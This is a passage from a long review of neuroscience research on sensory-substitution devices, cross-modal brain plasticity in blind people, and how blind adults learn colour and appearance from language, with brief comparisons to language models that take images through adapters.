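In sighted people, some areas of the visual brain respond most strongly to one kind of thing, such as faces or bodies. Researchers can use a device that converts images into sound to test whether an area responds to the same kind of thing when people hear the converted images.

In 2007, Amir Amedi and colleagues studied shape recognition in blind and sighted expert users of The vOICe, a device that converts images into sounds called soundscapes. Part of the lateral occipital area responds to objects that people see or touch. According to Deroy and Auvray, it also responded when the experts recognised objects by the shapes in their soundscapes. It did not respond when people had merely memorised which soundscape went with which object, or when they recognised an object by the noise it normally makes. The listener ends up thinking of the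 object in all three conditions, so activating the area evidently requires working out the object's shape, not just thinking of the object.

In 2014, Striem-Amit and Amedi found a similar result for the extrastriate body area, which responds strongly to pictures of human bodies. According to *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray, 2021), the area became active when people born blind recognised human silhouettes through The vOICe. Letters coded as sound activated an area that responds to written words. Cecchetti and colleagues add that motion felt through a touch device activated a motion area in both blind and sighted people.

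In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) scanned the six blind and ten sighted people who had trained for ten hours. The blind participants had all lost their sight before age two and remembered no visual experience. Their device, the PSVA, gives each pixel its own pitch, which rises from bottom to top and left to right, and the user explores the picture with head movements. Since people must keep still in a scanner, the researchers played them recordings of the picture being explored from either the top left or the top right. Participants heard two recordings and said whether the pictures were the same. When the pictures were identical, the recordings started from different corners, so participants could not answer by comparing the sounds directly.

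The sighted participants later looked at the same drawings, which let the researchers find the spot in the left fusiform gyrus that responds more to faces than to houses. At that spot, all six blind participants responded more to sound-coded faces than to sound-coded houses (p = 0.031, the lowest possible value for this test with six people). The sighted group had learned the sounds just as well but showed no significant preference for faces in the fusiform gyrus when listening.

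The result was consistent, at six out of six, but Plaza and colleagues acknowledge two other explanations for it. Participants knew which sounds were "faces", so the label could have produced the response. The faces may also have resembled each other more than the houses did, and some researchers think this area specialises in telling similar things apart. To test the first explanation, Plaza and colleagues suggest teaching a second group that the "face" sounds are objects and checking whether those sounds still produce the response. The groups also differed in age, with blind participants between 37 and 60 and sighted ones between 20 and 36. *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (Arbel, Heimler and Amedi, 2022) provides some support from people born blind who had learned faces through sound. Their fusiform gyrus also showed a preference for faces, and the response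 varied with the face's orientation. A label alone does not easily explain that variation, since the label is the same when the face is upside down.

All of these experiments compare an area's activity between categories. A stronger response to faces than to houses is evidence that the same area handles faces in both groups, but it gives little evidence about whether the two groups' representations of individual faces share the same geometry.

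### Shape, imagery or reading

Heimler and Amedi (2020), in *Are critical periods reversible in the adult brain?*, explain the results by proposing that brain areas specialise in computations rather than senses. On this account, the lateral occipital area works out shape from any signal that carries it. The device studies matter to their case because the learning happened in adulthood. A blind person who recognises cups by touch has done so since infancy, and early experience could have wired touch into the area. But people don't grow up hearing the shapes of cups. If sound can reach the same area after some tens of hours of adult training, the area must already have been able to work out shape from it.

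Visual imagery is a simpler explanation. A sighted user who hears "ooiieep" may picture a rising line, which can activate visual areas. Someone born blind has no remembered sights, but knowing about the object could still trigger signals back to these areas. Cecchetti and colleagues cite evidence that responses in the visual cortex of blind users come mainly from such "top-down" connections. However, Stiles's 2015 doctoral thesis reports that visual regions responded to device sounds even when people listened passively or had to attend to something else, so deliberate imagery is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

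Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues used a behavioural test to look for automatic links between hearing and vision. They trained 16 sighted people on The vOICe for three hours and compared them with 16 untrained people. Everyone had to identify four sounds, each the code for a line at a different angle, while irrelevant lines appeared on a screen. After training, the lines interfered with the trained group's answers, so hearing the sounds had come to involve some process that seeing lines also uses. People may have pictured the lines when they heard the sounds, or the brain may convert both sounds and lines into a common format. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

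Activity in the visual cortex does not have to feel visual. Deroy and Auvray describe an experiment in which researchers magnetically stimulated the visual cortex of blind people who had trained with a tongue display. Three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people felt something on the tongue, though none had before training.

Deroy and Auvray argue that using a device is more like learning to read than like gaining a sense. A child who learns to read already understands speech. Writing preserves the sound structure of words, so reading gives her a second route, through sight, to meanings she could already reach by hearing. A device likewise gives its user a second route to things she already knows. She can identify a right angle through The vOICe because she knows what a right angle is.

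This account fits the way people learn. Training usually includes explicit instruction, and users identify new objects faster when the objects belong to a category from training. Reich and Amedi's trainers had to explain to blind users that things look smaller when they are farther away, which the users found odd because things don't feel smaller at arm's length. The account also fits the devices' limits. Deroy and Auvray note that nobody had shown users tracking several objects at once, as sighted people can. Beginners seem to rely more on hearing than on anything visual. Among Haigh and colleagues' sighted novices, acuity was higher in those with more musical training but was unrelated to the vividness of their visual imagery.

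Reich and Amedi's users succeeded with pictures they had never encountered, which suggests that they weren't looking up memorised sounds. Both the shape-computation account and the reading account predict this, since a reader can also sound out a word she has never seen. Both are also compatible with a shape area responding, because decoding the sound means recovering the layout. The accounts make different predictions about a shape that resembles nothing the user has felt or heard described. She should be able to learn it if her brain computes shape directly from the signal, but should struggle if the device works like reading. In 2012, Deroy and Auvray knew of no test of this.

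### When a brain area accepts a new signal

The sighted people in the face experiment learned the sounds but did not show the brain response, so something besides learning must determine whether a specialised area responds. Damera, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* that the new signal must match how the area already codes its usual input.

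In one study, twenty people without sensory impairments learned to recognise spoken words as patterns of vibration on the skin. Some learned a code that closely followed the timing of speech, to which the auditory cortex is sensitive. The others learned a code that gave similar words similar patterns but did not follow the timing. Both groups learned the words equally well. After training, the vibrations activated speech areas in the auditory cortex only in the group whose code followed the timing of speech. This was also the only group in which these areas became more strongly coupled with areas that process touch.

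The two groups would have looked identical in a behavioural test because they made the same judgements about the same words, but their brains used different processes to reach them. Damera and colleagues suggest that people with the mismatched code may instead have learned an arbitrary association between each pattern and its word. *Can you feel what I am saying?* (2026) provides related evidence that timing matters. Vibrations in time with a speaker's voice helped people follow that voice among several others, and their right auditory cortex tracked its syllables more closely.

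Matching may be less important in blind people, whose visual areas have no competing visual input. That would explain why the blind participants in the face experiment showed a response and the sighted ones did not, although six people are too few to be sure. It's also unclear what counts as a match for pictures. In *Learning visual-to-auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image-to-sound mapping*, Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025) compared how well 60 sighted adults learned The vOICe's usual code, an inverted one and a control with a single tone, and concluded that the mapping is flexible. If so, people can learn a code in which high pitch doesn't stand for high position. But Damera's result shows that codes people learn equally well may not make equal use of the brain's existing areas.

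### The layout comes from the camera

All these codes preserve the layout of the image. The vOICe's soundscapes preserve it well enough that a computer can reconstruct the picture from the sound. Two corners that are close together in the picture are close in pitch and time, and a gap between two objects is a gap in the sound. The user has to learn to extract this structure but does not have to discover it independently. Experiments with these devices therefore test whether the brain can use its existing processes to interpret the same information in a new form. They do not test whether two learners with different data, such as photographs and sentences, arrive at the same concept of a dog.

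Blind users already know shapes such as squares by touch. Whether they can recognise the sound a device makes for a square without help is a new version of Molyneux's question. Stiles and Shimojo (2015) came close to testing this in *Auditory Sensory Substitution is Intuitive and Automatic with Texture Stimuli*. Four blind people matched device sounds to patterns they could feel, a task on which guessing would score 33%. Before training they scored 46% on bars and 44% on dots, neither reliably above chance. After training they scored 65% and 58%. Most device studies provide even less evidence on this question, because training teaches users the link between sound and touch. Reich and Amedi's trainers, for example, gave users raised versions of the pictures to feel as feedback.

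Developers do something similar when they feed images to a language model through an adapter. In both cases, a learner that got its concepts elsewhere receives pictures in a form that its input channel can take. But The vOICe's code stays fixed and the user's brain does all the adapting, whereas training adjusts the adapter and can leave the language model unchanged. The user also has to find the objects among the pixels herself, because a camera has no concepts, while the language model receives its input from a vision encoder that has already learned to separate dogs from cars. Success with a simple adapter can therefore be evidence that the encoder and the language model separately learned structures that fit each other, which no experiment with a camera and headphones can provide. The nearest machine equivalent of The vOICe would be to send raw pixels to a language model in a fixed code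 and train the model itself until it could use them.

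## Brain areas that respond to the same content from different senses

Starting in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues connected the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound.

### Ferrets with rewired auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, which has separate parts for sight and hearing. When the ferrets were a day old, the researchers cut the auditory part off from its usual input, and nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into it. The auditory part still connected to the primary auditory cortex, so that area developed with visual signals instead of auditory ones.

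In normal primary visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that prefer the same angle sit together. These clusters fan out around points where all the angles meet, like the vanes of a pinwheel. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports pinwheels in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. Individual neurons there were as selective about angle as neurons in normal visual cortex, whereas the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets showed no visual response. Within the rewired auditory cortex, the long-range connections to one spot came from about 12 patches of neurons, as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

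The map was cruder than a normal one. It had 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its clusters were larger and less evenly spaced.

A companion experiment showed that the ferrets could use the signals. The laboratory rewired one side of the brain, trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, and then showed them lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The animals responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with poorer acuity than normal. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex in one ferret, its detection of lights dropped sharply but its detection of sounds did not.

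In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) point out that an animal doesn't need an orientation map to detect a light, so the experiment did not show that the ferrets used their maps. They suggest that the primary visual and auditory areas have similar circuits, which process any input in much the same way. Sur's group had drawn a similar conclusion. It remains unknown whether an area with quite different circuits, such as the prefrontal cortex, would also have developed pinwheels.

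In the ferrets, visual input reached the auditory cortex and produced a roughly visual representation there. In people born blind, the visual cortex receives input from other senses, such as hearing and touch. If input alone determined what an area does, their visual areas should have little in common with those of sighted people.

### The metamodal account

In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton proposed that the cortex consists of "operators that execute a given function or computation regardless of sensory input modality" (quoted in Park and Fine, 2024, *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*). This is called the metamodal account, and Heimler and Amedi's explanation of the device studies is a version of it.

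Discussions of the evidence often merge three claims. The weakest is that the same brain area is active in blind and sighted people. A stronger claim is that the area prefers the same category in both groups, for example by responding more to faces than to chairs. The strongest is that the area uses the same code in both groups, meaning that its patterns of activity match closely enough for a researcher who has learned to read them in one group to read them in the other. The second claim can be true without the third, because an area could prefer faces in both groups but tell people apart by the shape of the nose in one group and by the voice in the other.

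Area MT responds to visual motion in sighted people, and to moving sounds and movement across the skin in people born blind. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Reveals Auditory Motion Information in MT+* reports that only blind participants had a strong overall response to moving sounds, but that the detailed pattern of activity carried some information about the movement in sighted participants too. *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing* reports that the direction of a moving sound could not be read from this area's activity in sighted people or in people who had lost their sight late.

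The two results may be compatible, because the successful test involved telling a lot of movement from a little, which is easier than telling left from right. In some earlier reports, the responses to sound in sighted people may also have come from areas neighbouring MT. In the most widely cited report, only two of the eight locations were close to where MT should be.

Even in blind people, MT may process sound differently from sight. MT is usually described as tracking a visible object's position continuously, but Park and Fine found that both blind and sighted people judge a sound's movement from where it starts and stops. They suggest that MT may take on moving sounds because it supplies motion information to areas that guide the body, however that information is computed. MT would then prefer motion in both blind and sighted people but compute it differently in each group.

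### Faces by touch

MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* describes an experiment by N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (2020). Fifteen people born blind and 15 sighted people felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes while lying in a scanner. The fusiform face area, which responds strongly when sighted people look at faces, responded more to the touched faces than to the other objects, by a similar amount in both groups. The response was weaker than when sighted people looked at faces. Kanwisher was not surprised to see it in the sighted group, who could picture the faces they were touching, but people born blind presumably could not.

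The researchers also tested why this particular area comes to prefer faces. A general preference for curved shapes does not seem to explain it, because the area showed no such preference when blind participants felt spheres, eggs and cubes. Input from the centre of the retina, where faces usually fall when people look at them, cannot explain the preference in people who have never had input from the retina. The results fit better with a third explanation, that the preference depends on the area's connections with the rest of the brain. The researchers measured how closely activity in the area rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain, and trained a model to predict the location of the face response from these connections. A model trained on sighted people could predict the location in blind people, and vice versa.

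These results don't prove that the preference is inborn, since people born blind have touched faces before. Neuroskeptic, in *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, thinks they still count against the theory that the area specialises in whatever a person has seen or handled most, because blind people are unlikely to have felt very many faces. As with the sound-coded faces, the label alone could have produced the response. In a follow-up with seven of the blind participants, the same area preferred sounds such as laughing and chewing, which contain no face shape, so shape analysis alone is less likely to be the full explanation.

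### Category maps from natural sounds

The ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, has regions that respond most to faces, bodies, tools or scenes, in roughly the same arrangement in everyone. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports a test of whether these regions represent categories the same way in people without sight. Fourteen people born blind listened to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, and 20 sighted people heard the same sounds and also saw pictures. The patterns of brain activity that the sounds produced in blind people predicted which category of picture a sighted person was seeing. This held even for participants born without eyes, whose brains had never received any signal from light.

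The researchers could also use activity in the primary visual cortex to tell the sounds apart. But the patterns that distinguished the sounds there did not distinguish the pictures, so the area held information about the sounds without a code for the categories that sounds and pictures shared.

Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, looked more closely at the geometry of the representations. They used eight categories, including animals, human voices, tools and large machines. Sixteen sighted people saw pictures, while 16 people blind from early in life and 17 other sighted people heard sounds. For each of the 28 pairs of categories, the researchers used a decoder to tell the two apart from brain activity, where chance accuracy was 50%. They treated the decoder's accuracy as the distance between the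 two categories, because similar activity patterns are hard to distinguish. They could then compare the groups' tables of distances, as in RSA.

| | Sighted, looking | Blind, listening | Sighted, listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy in early visual cortex | 69% | 55% | 51% |
| Decoding accuracy in ventral visual cortex | 71% | 57% | 54% |
| Correlation of ventral distances with those of the sighted people looking | – | 0.34 | 0.10 |
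| Average correlation of ventral distances between two people in the group | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.03 |

Noisy scanner data and faint responses to sounds in this area help explain why the correlation is only 0.34. Two blind listeners agreed at only 0.10 on average, while a blind listener and a sighted viewer agreed at 0.17. If both groups had exactly the same underlying arrangement and individuals departed from it only through noise, agreement between the groups should be about $\sqrt{0.42\times0.10}=0.20$. This estimate is rough, because a small change in the 0.10 would shift it considerably. But the observed 0.17 is close to it, which suggests that most of what the blind listeners had in common was an arrangement they shared with sighted viewers.

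The two groups differed systematically over animals. The main division was between living and non-living things in sighted people looking at pictures, but between humans and everything else in blind people, with animals on the same side as tools and machines. When participants rated how alike the items were, the blind participants' ratings also separated animals from humans. So this part of the geometry differed along with the judgements, though the judgements differed only slightly overall, with the blind group's ratings correlating at 0.89 with those of the sighted people who had seen pictures.

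The area might be sorting the sounds by acoustics if those in each category sound alike. Pitch did not predict the distances in blind people, whereas their ratings did, though weakly (0.12). Pitch is only one acoustic property, but *Impact of blindness onset on the representation of sound categories*, which extends the same research to people who lost their sight later, reports that blindness also left the coding of other acoustic properties, such as harmonicity, unchanged, while altering the coding of human voices as a category.

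### Language and arithmetic in the visual cortex

The metamodal account has more trouble explaining the visual cortex of people born blind. Parts of it respond to speech, and respond more strongly to meaningful words and to sentences with complicated grammar. They also respond to mental arithmetic, more strongly when the sums are harder, and to tasks that require suppressing or switching a response. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, review this evidence and note that partly different regions respond to language, control and memory retrieval. None of these is a visual task delivered through another sense; sighted people, for example, do not use the visual cortex to parse spoken sentences.

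The neuroscientist Marina Bedny therefore proposed that the cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that the same area can develop unrelated functions. Its function depends on the signals it receives during development. In a sighted child, signals from the eyes dominate the visual cortex. In a child born blind, signals from areas that handle language and reasoning dominate instead, and the visual cortex takes on some of the same functions. The proposal predicts stronger effects in people blind from birth than in people who lost their sight as adults, and researchers have mostly found this for language and mathematics.

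The two accounts make different predictions about the visual word form area, a patch on the left underside of the brain that responds to written words in people who can read. In blind readers, it responds to Braille. On the metamodal account, the patch does the same job in blind and sighted readers but receives letters through touch in blind readers. On the pluripotent account, it has joined the language system in blind people and should respond to language in general. Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues tested this in 2017 with ten people born blind and 15 sighted people. The patch responded to written words in both groups, but it responded to the grammatical complexity of spoken sentences only in the blind group.

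Makin and Krakauer instead cite the finding that sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch also activate the word form area. This is good evidence that touch can activate the area in people who aren't blind, but it doesn't explain the response to spoken grammar. Both findings could be right if the area can respond to letters read by touch in anyone, but becomes less specialised for reading in people who never see print.

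Even if the visual cortex changed function completely in blind people, that would be little evidence about whether they have the same concepts as sighted people. A blind person who parses sentences partly with the visual cortex can still understand them exactly as a sighted person does.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer think neuroscientists use the word "reorganisation" far too freely. They would reserve it for cases where a brain area receives a new input, performs a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain, and the new input and computation affect behaviour. In their view, no known case, including the ferrets, meets all three criteria.

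One argument about blindness is that more activity in the visual cortex need not mean new input. Signals from sound and touch may already reach the visual cortex of sighted people, too faintly to notice, and become prominent when vision is absent. *Metaplasticity framework for cross-modal synaptic plasticity in adults* (Lee, 2023) describes how this could happen. Neurons strengthen a connection when its activity passes a threshold, and the threshold falls when a neuron has been quiet for a while. If a visual neuron loses its main input, connections that were previously too weak can pass the lower threshold and grow stronger. In adult mice kept without vision, the sideways connections in the visual cortex strengthened, while those that normally carry the visual signal did not. Some of the sideways connections can carry signals from other senses, so no new wiring is necessary.

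They also argue that the higher visual areas, where the effects of blindness are clearest, were never purely visual. They cite Mattioni's results, in which sighted listeners showed a weaker version of the blind listeners' response. Mattioni and colleagues doubt that visual imagery explains the sighted listeners' response, because the sounds followed each other quickly, leaving little time to form an image, and because activity in the early visual cortex, which imagery should also activate, did not distinguish the sounds.

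Experiments on deaf cats offer more direct evidence about function, because researchers can temporarily switch off a small brain area by cooling it. In three cats deafened soon after birth, cooling an auditory area that normally locates sounds almost abolished their ability to locate things by sight on the side opposite the cooled area, but it had no such effect in hearing cats. The area was still locating things, but now by sight, as the metamodal account predicts. Cooling a visual area, however, abolished the same ability in both deaf and hearing cats. Evidently the auditory area had begun to help with vision but could not replace the visual area.

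Some children who gain sight when cataracts are removed as late as age 12 see something immediately, and even experience the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another. This is another argument against the idea that other functions had taken over the visual cortex, since restoring its input should then do little good. The argument is strong against a complete takeover but weaker against a partial one, because the children in Project Prakash had trouble seeing whole objects even weeks after surgery.

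Language and arithmetic are the hardest cases for Makin and Krakauer. They reply that these tasks are complicated and have many confounds, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the primary visual cortex contributes to them. Magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex does impair Braille reading and the processing of word meanings in blind people, but its effects spread beyond the target. They also find it suspicious that, in one study, stimulation over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than stimulation over the area that processes touch from the reading hand.

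Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, and they don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. But they doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain responses that depend on the task and its difficulty. This reply is only partly convincing. If the visual cortex receives stronger signals from language areas, and those areas work harder on complicated sentences, the visual cortex could show the effect of difficulty without parsing the sentences itself. Better evidence that disrupting the visual cortex alone impairs performance on the task would settle the matter.

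Park and Fine suggest a compromise in which an area could keep its functions even while taking on tasks that look unrelated. The primary visual cortex already learns sequences and responds to how predictable and familiar an input is, and language, arithmetic and working memory might reuse those abilities. But almost any task involves sequences or prediction, so the claim can't be tested without a precise description of the area's abilities.

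The connections of the visual cortex give some support to both accounts. According to Xiao and colleagues, the ventral areas of blind people keep connections much like those of sighted people, as the metamodal account predicts. The layout of connections between the primary visual cortex and its neighbours also survives, even in people born without eyes. But the visual cortex as a whole becomes more closely coupled with networks for language and control, as the pluripotent account predicts. Early-blind and late-blind people also show similar changes in how the ventral areas represent categories of sound, whereas responses to language are stronger in people born blind. Each account may well be right about different parts of the visual cortex.

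### Shared codes in sighted people

Researchers can present the same content to sighted people in two forms within a single experiment, such as a film and a sentence. They can then train a decoder on a brain area's activity during the films and test it on the area's activity during the sentences. If the decoder succeeds, the area uses a code that is at least partly common to both.

*Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions* describes such a test with videos of actions and sentences about them. In each of several areas in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, one decoder could identify the action people were watching, and another could identify the action they were reading about. A decoder trained on one format and tested on the other succeeded in only one area, at the side and towards the back of the left temporal lobe. In the frontal and parietal areas,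 the data were about five to nine times more likely if the code did not carry over between formats than if it did. Because these areas responded to both formats, a study that measured only which areas were active would have counted them as shared.

Even when a decoder trained on one sense works on another, the shared pattern may play no part in recognition. People may silently name an action as they watch it, or picture it as they read, and either habit could produce such a pattern. Timing can help test this. *Late Cross-Modal Biases in Neural Spatial Representations Revealed by EEG Decoding* reports on brain signals recorded at the scalp while people saw or heard something at different locations. Decoders could read the location from about 95 milliseconds after a flash and 145 milliseconds after a sound, but a decoder trained on one sense began to work on the other only at about 205 milliseconds.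 Each sense seems to start with its own code and reach a common one soon afterwards, probably too soon for people to have named the location in words. Location is simpler than the concept of a dog, though, and a common code for dogs might take longer or need a different part of the brain.

A decoder also gives weaker evidence than stitching two AI models together. It shows that a researcher's program can read both formats in the same way, but only an intervention could show whether the next brain area does too.

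### The anterior temporal lobe as a hub

In 2007, Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out an influential theory that concepts depend on a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, near the temples, and on "spokes" that connect it to areas for sight, sound, touch, movement and speech. The spokes hold what a dog looks like, how it barks and how its fur feels. The hub links these features and represents how similar things are overall. This is useful because no single sense reliably shows what kind of thing something is. A light bulb, for example, is shaped rather like a pear but isn't edible.

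The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that destroys the anterior temporal lobes first. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of things, however researchers test it. Someone who can no longer name a picture of a duck also has trouble matching it to its quack or drawing it from memory. Across all the senses at once, patients tend to keep what is typical of a broad category and lose what is particular to its members. One patient, for example, drew a duck with four legs. Damage to a spoke should instead impair only one sense or one kind of feature.

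Semantic dementia provides limited evidence about the hub because the damage spreads beyond it as the disease advances. Magnetic stimulation in healthy people provides a better test because its effects are brief and more local. Stimulation over the anterior temporal lobe slowed people's naming of all kinds of objects, while stimulation over a parietal area involved in handling things slowed only their naming of objects that people handle.

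The decoding results do not fit neatly with a single hub in the anterior temporal lobes, because the area where videos and sentences shared a code is much farther back in the temporal lobe. Actions may have their own area where different kinds of input converge. Scanners also pick up a poor signal from the anterior temporal lobes, which are close to air-filled spaces in the skull, so failing to find a shared code there is weak evidence that none exists.

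On this mixed account of concepts, a person born blind has the same hub as a sighted person but lacks one spoke. Colour is the clearest test of the account because only vision can detect it, and researchers have studied how the brain stores knowledge of colour in people born blind.

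## Knowledge of a sense one lacks: people born blind and text-only models

John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a person born blind what colour is. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount his example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow. This person could repeat the fact while believing that "yellow" refers to the flower's texture.

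In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

Even so, blind children seem slower to start using such words. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf or Blind*, Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) used parents' reports to compare 36 young blind children with 72 sighted children who could say the same number of words. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

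### Verbs of seeing

Among adults, the difference is hard to find. In a 2019 study by Marina Bedny and colleagues, 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people rated how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The 119 verbs included verbs for looking, giving off light (such as "twinkle" and "glow") and moving. A separate group of sighted people provided reference ratings, and the blind participants agreed with these about as well as the other sighted participants did. For the light verbs, the correlation with the reference ratings was 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. For the motion verbs, it was 0.72 and 0.75.

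Bao and Hasson (2024) reanalysed these ratings in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*. They used GloVe, a program that represents each word as 300 numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. For each group and type of verb, they searched for the subset of those numbers that best predicted the ratings. The two groups' subsets were nearly the same for verbs about light but overlapped much less for motion verbs and for verbs like "learn" and "discover". Bao and Hasson conclude that blindness changes the meaning of some everyday verbs.

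That conclusion seems too strong. Each type of verb provided only about 105 pairs to fit, so many different subsets of the 300 numbers could probably fit about equally well. For verbs like "learn", the best subset had 25 numbers for the blind group and 126 for the sighted group, yet the two subsets predicted the ratings almost equally well (0.74 and 0.77). A little noise in the ratings could change which subset fits best.

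Still, people can give the same ratings while representing a verb differently. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) asked 25 early-blind and 25 sighted people to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar". Participants kept their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered fewer "take" phrases with their hands behind their backs, presumably because the posture interferes with imagining the action.

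Dutriaux and Bottini expected the same effect on "see" phrases in blind people, who explore objects with their hands. Posture affected memory for these phrases only in the blind group, but that group remembered more of them with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what the theory behind the experiment predicted. The result is still some evidence that "see" involves the hands more for blind people than for sighted people.

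### Relations between colours

Blind adults know that red is more like orange than green. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, adds that they know colours form a circle. They also share many colour associations with sighted people, such as blue with cold and red with hot. Campbell and colleagues cite evidence that the contexts where colour words appear in ordinary language predict these associations in both groups.

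Some associations are weaker without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language must teach some of this association, since blind people have no other way to learn it. Seeing may strengthen it, or sighted people may pay more attention to what others say about colours.

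### Sorting animals by appearance

Kim and colleagues asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They then compared the piles and measured how easily sighted people could describe theirs, using an index that is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two groups' average sortings | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
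| Average correlation of a sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of a blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of a blind person with the blind group | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

When sorting animals by shape, blind people agreed with sighted people as much as with each other, so there is no sign that they share a different arrangement of their own. When sorting by colour, they hardly agreed even with each other. Sighted people put white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan) in one pile and pink ones (pig and flamingo) in another, but the blind group's sortings showed neither pile.

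Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This works less well for colour, because closely related animals can have quite different colours. If blind people had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest property to describe.

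The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than sighted people to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%). Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inferring the answer worked better here than relying on appearance.

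The blind and sighted groups agreed more on coarse distinctions than on fine ones. Both judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears larger than cows. When sorting by shape, only the sighted group separated gorillas, bears and sloths from other four-legged animals.

Part of the gap may come from knowing less about animals in general. Blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, and they also agreed less with the sighted group when sorting animals by diet, which does not depend on appearance. But this does not explain why they did so much worse on colour than on shape. Locke's explanation might account for that difference. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" to a remembered colour, whereas a blind person has only a link between two words, which may be harder to remember. Kim and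 colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

Other researchers doubt that blind people need to infer an animal's appearance from its kind. According to Campbell and colleagues, Molly Lewis and co-authors found that patterns of word use predicted how blind and sighted people matched animals to colours, and predicted blind people's answers better. A blind person might pick up these patterns without reasoning about kinds or remembering any particular description. Kim, Elli and Bedny replied that inference is still the key to learning appearance from language. The two explanations are hard to separate because people talk about animals of the same kind in similar ways.

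### Why things have the colours they have

An object's colour should be easier to infer when there is a reason for it. In *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues describe an early version of research they published in full in 2021. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to name the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and artefacts, such as cars, and to say how likely it was that two things of the same kind would have the same colour.

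Blind participants knew the specific colours of fewer objects. Only half of them said that bananas are yellow, whereas all the sighted participants did. But both groups made the same judgements about whether two objects of the same kind would share a colour, even when the objects were unfamiliar. For example, they thought that two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. A person who doesn't know that stop signs are red can still work this out from the fact that drivers need to recognise them. Blind participants also gave detailed, coherent explanations of why things have the colours they do.

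Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 artefacts was likely to have. The artefacts came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours helps one artefact in each pair serve its purpose, but is irrelevant or distracting in the other.

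Both groups gave the first kind more colours, by statistically the same amount. Blind participants' estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. The two groups' explanations differed more than their estimates. One sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that "colors grab a kid's attention".

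Blind and sighted people agreed less about the size of the difference within each pair. These differences correlated at 0.86 between two groups of sighted people, but only at 0.51 between blind and sighted people. So a blind person can reason correctly that children's books have many colours, but may not know exactly how many more they have than manuals.

### Gestures, features and touch

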